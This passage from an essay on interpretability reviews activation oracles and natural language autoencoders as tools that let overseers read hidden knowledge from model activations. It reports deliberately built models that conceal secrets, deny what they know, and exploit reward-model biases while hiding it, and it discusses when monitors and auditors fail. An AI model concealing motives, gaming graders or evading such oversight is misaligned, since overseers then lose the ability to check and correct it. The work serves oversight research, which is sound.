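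To test this, researchers need models with a secret that the researchers already know. Mallen and colleagues planted knowledge in models for this kind of test in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023). Karvonen and colleagues used a set of secret-keeping models by Cywiński and colleagues. Twenty of these hint at a secret word but avoid stating it. Others answer as though the user has a particular gender and deny knowing it, which makes them an especially close match for a hidden cause. A third type follows a coded instruction without revealing it.

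The oracle's training included no activations from fine-tuned models. It named the secret word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals, and found the coded instruction in 59%, compared with 52%. But on one of the three tasks, a method that only prompted the model did better than the oracle. Karvonen and colleagues also taught models facts about 100 fictional people, then gave the oracle activations from a text that contained only the person's name. With three open-weight models, the oracle answered about 14% of questions correctly, while the models answered over 80% when asked directly. Failing to read information from a model's activations is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks that information.

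A correct answer can be misleading too, because the oracle is itself a capable language model. It may recover the target's input from the activations and infer the answer from that text, a problem known as text inversion. In the clerk's office, an oracle could reconstruct the log and infer a warning from the three rejections in it, even if the predictor had never represented a warning. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that text inversion explains many apparent successes. It also reports that the answers were often too vague to be proved wrong, and that oracles made up details when asked for more.

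In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) tried to correct this with better training questions. They had another model split a piece of the target's reasoning in two and write a question about the second part that would be hard to answer from the text of the first. With this and other changes, the score on their benchmark rose from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. But oracles trained further on particular tasks never beat a simple linear probe, so a probe still seems the better choice when labels exist.

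An overseer also has to know when to trust an answer. On the secret-word task, Bauer and colleagues asked the same question ten times and kept an answer only if it came up at least eight times. This kept 19.4% of the answers and raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3%. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compared five measures of confidence on four oracles. The numerical confidence that the oracles stated was useless, and one oracle's was higher on average for wrong answers than for right ones.

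Listing 20 candidate words and comparing the probabilities the oracle gave them worked best, and more than doubled accuracy in some cases. This method works only if the list includes the true answer. When there are only two options, their order can also bias the result. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) therefore asks whether a model believes it is "in evaluation or in deployment", then swaps the two options and averages the results.

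*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (Bersia and Gaintseva, 2026) found that training an oracle on the model under investigation can make it worse at reading that model. The study trained oracles on activations from models with a secret word. In the clearest case, an oracle trained on the original model named the secret word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a model with a different secret and 35% for oracles trained on a model with the same secret. Probes could still detect the word inside these oracles, so they failed at turning the information into an answer. The effect was smaller for models that refused to discuss their secrets.

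The oracle may have learned to leave the secret out because it was present throughout training but was never the right answer to a question. An overseer who doesn't know about the clerk's warnings would likewise write no training questions about them. The oracle could then become a version of the human simulator, reporting only the kinds of things the overseer already knew to ask about.

### Explanations without questions

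A natural language autoencoder does not need questions with known answers. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. Descriptions that lead to better reconstructions get a higher reward. In the versions they evaluated, the reconstructions explained 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

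This objective doesn't require the words to have their usual meanings. The two models could develop a private code, just as an autoencoder can mix its features and undo the mixing later. In some early runs, the descriptions turned into garbled text while the reconstructions improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prevented this by first training both models on ordinary summaries, which is where the words get their meanings. To check for a code, they paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts or translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, which suggests that later training preserved the meanings.

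In one of their cases, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. Well before the reply began, the descriptions of its activations referred to a user whose first language was Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which somebody had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. The method had apparently revealed the model's inference about the user, but that inference rested on spurious cues, so an overseer who took it as fact would have been wrong.

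The descriptions also contain many false statements about the text the model has just read. Statements about broad themes are more reliable than statements about details, and statements that recur over several neighbouring tokens are more reliable than those that don't. Researchers found these patterns in statements they could check against the text, and the patterns may not hold for statements about what the model believes.

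Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a planted motive, so that their test had a known answer. The model had learned from invented documents that the models which score AI answers share certain biases, such as favouring chocolate in recipes. Further training taught it to exploit these biases and hide that it was doing so. An AI auditor then had to find the motive behind the odd behaviour without access to the training data. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the autoencoder's descriptions and less than 3% of the time with other tools. Descriptions from an autoencoder trained on a later layer mentioned particular biases but not the idea that connected them.

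These planted secrets may be easier to find than natural ones. Bersia and Gaintseva's probes could identify a model's secret word almost perfectly even when the conversation was about something else, which suggests fine-tuning had left a permanent mark on the activations. A predictor that learned about warnings from millions of ordinary records might have no such mark. Karvonen and colleagues mixed ordinary conversations into some of their fine-tuning data to reduce this problem, but they describe their benchmarks as simplified and narrow.

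### Does a method that works need a proof?

A practical researcher could reply that this theory is unnecessary, because we can use a method that finds planted secrets and passes tests on new data even if no one has proved that its features are unique. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues attribute a similar view to Nanda and colleagues, who propose judging interpretability methods by their success on well-chosen practical tasks. The view has some support, since researchers have already used directions in activations to make models refuse requests, without any guarantee of identifiability.

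Joshi, Mueller and colleagues answer that success on a test supports a wider conclusion only if explanations that fail elsewhere would also fail the test. In the clerk's office, suppose the overseer tests two probes on new vendors with clear logs. The probe that uses the count agrees with every label, while the probe that uses the mailbox agrees with about 99.5% of them. The probe that uses the count is the wrong one, and a larger test of the same kind would only make the overseer more confident in it.

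This is an argument for better tests as much as for proofs. Opening the mailbox for 20 new vendors would expose the wrong probe without any theorem. A proof also depends on assumptions that somebody has to check, and nobody has a full list of the concepts that vary in real text. But the overseer can learn from identifiability theory to look for cases where the competing explanations disagree. If suspicion and bad mood always occur together, a larger test set won't separate them. The overseer would have to create cases where only one occurs, for example by giving the clerk bad news unrelated to any vendor.
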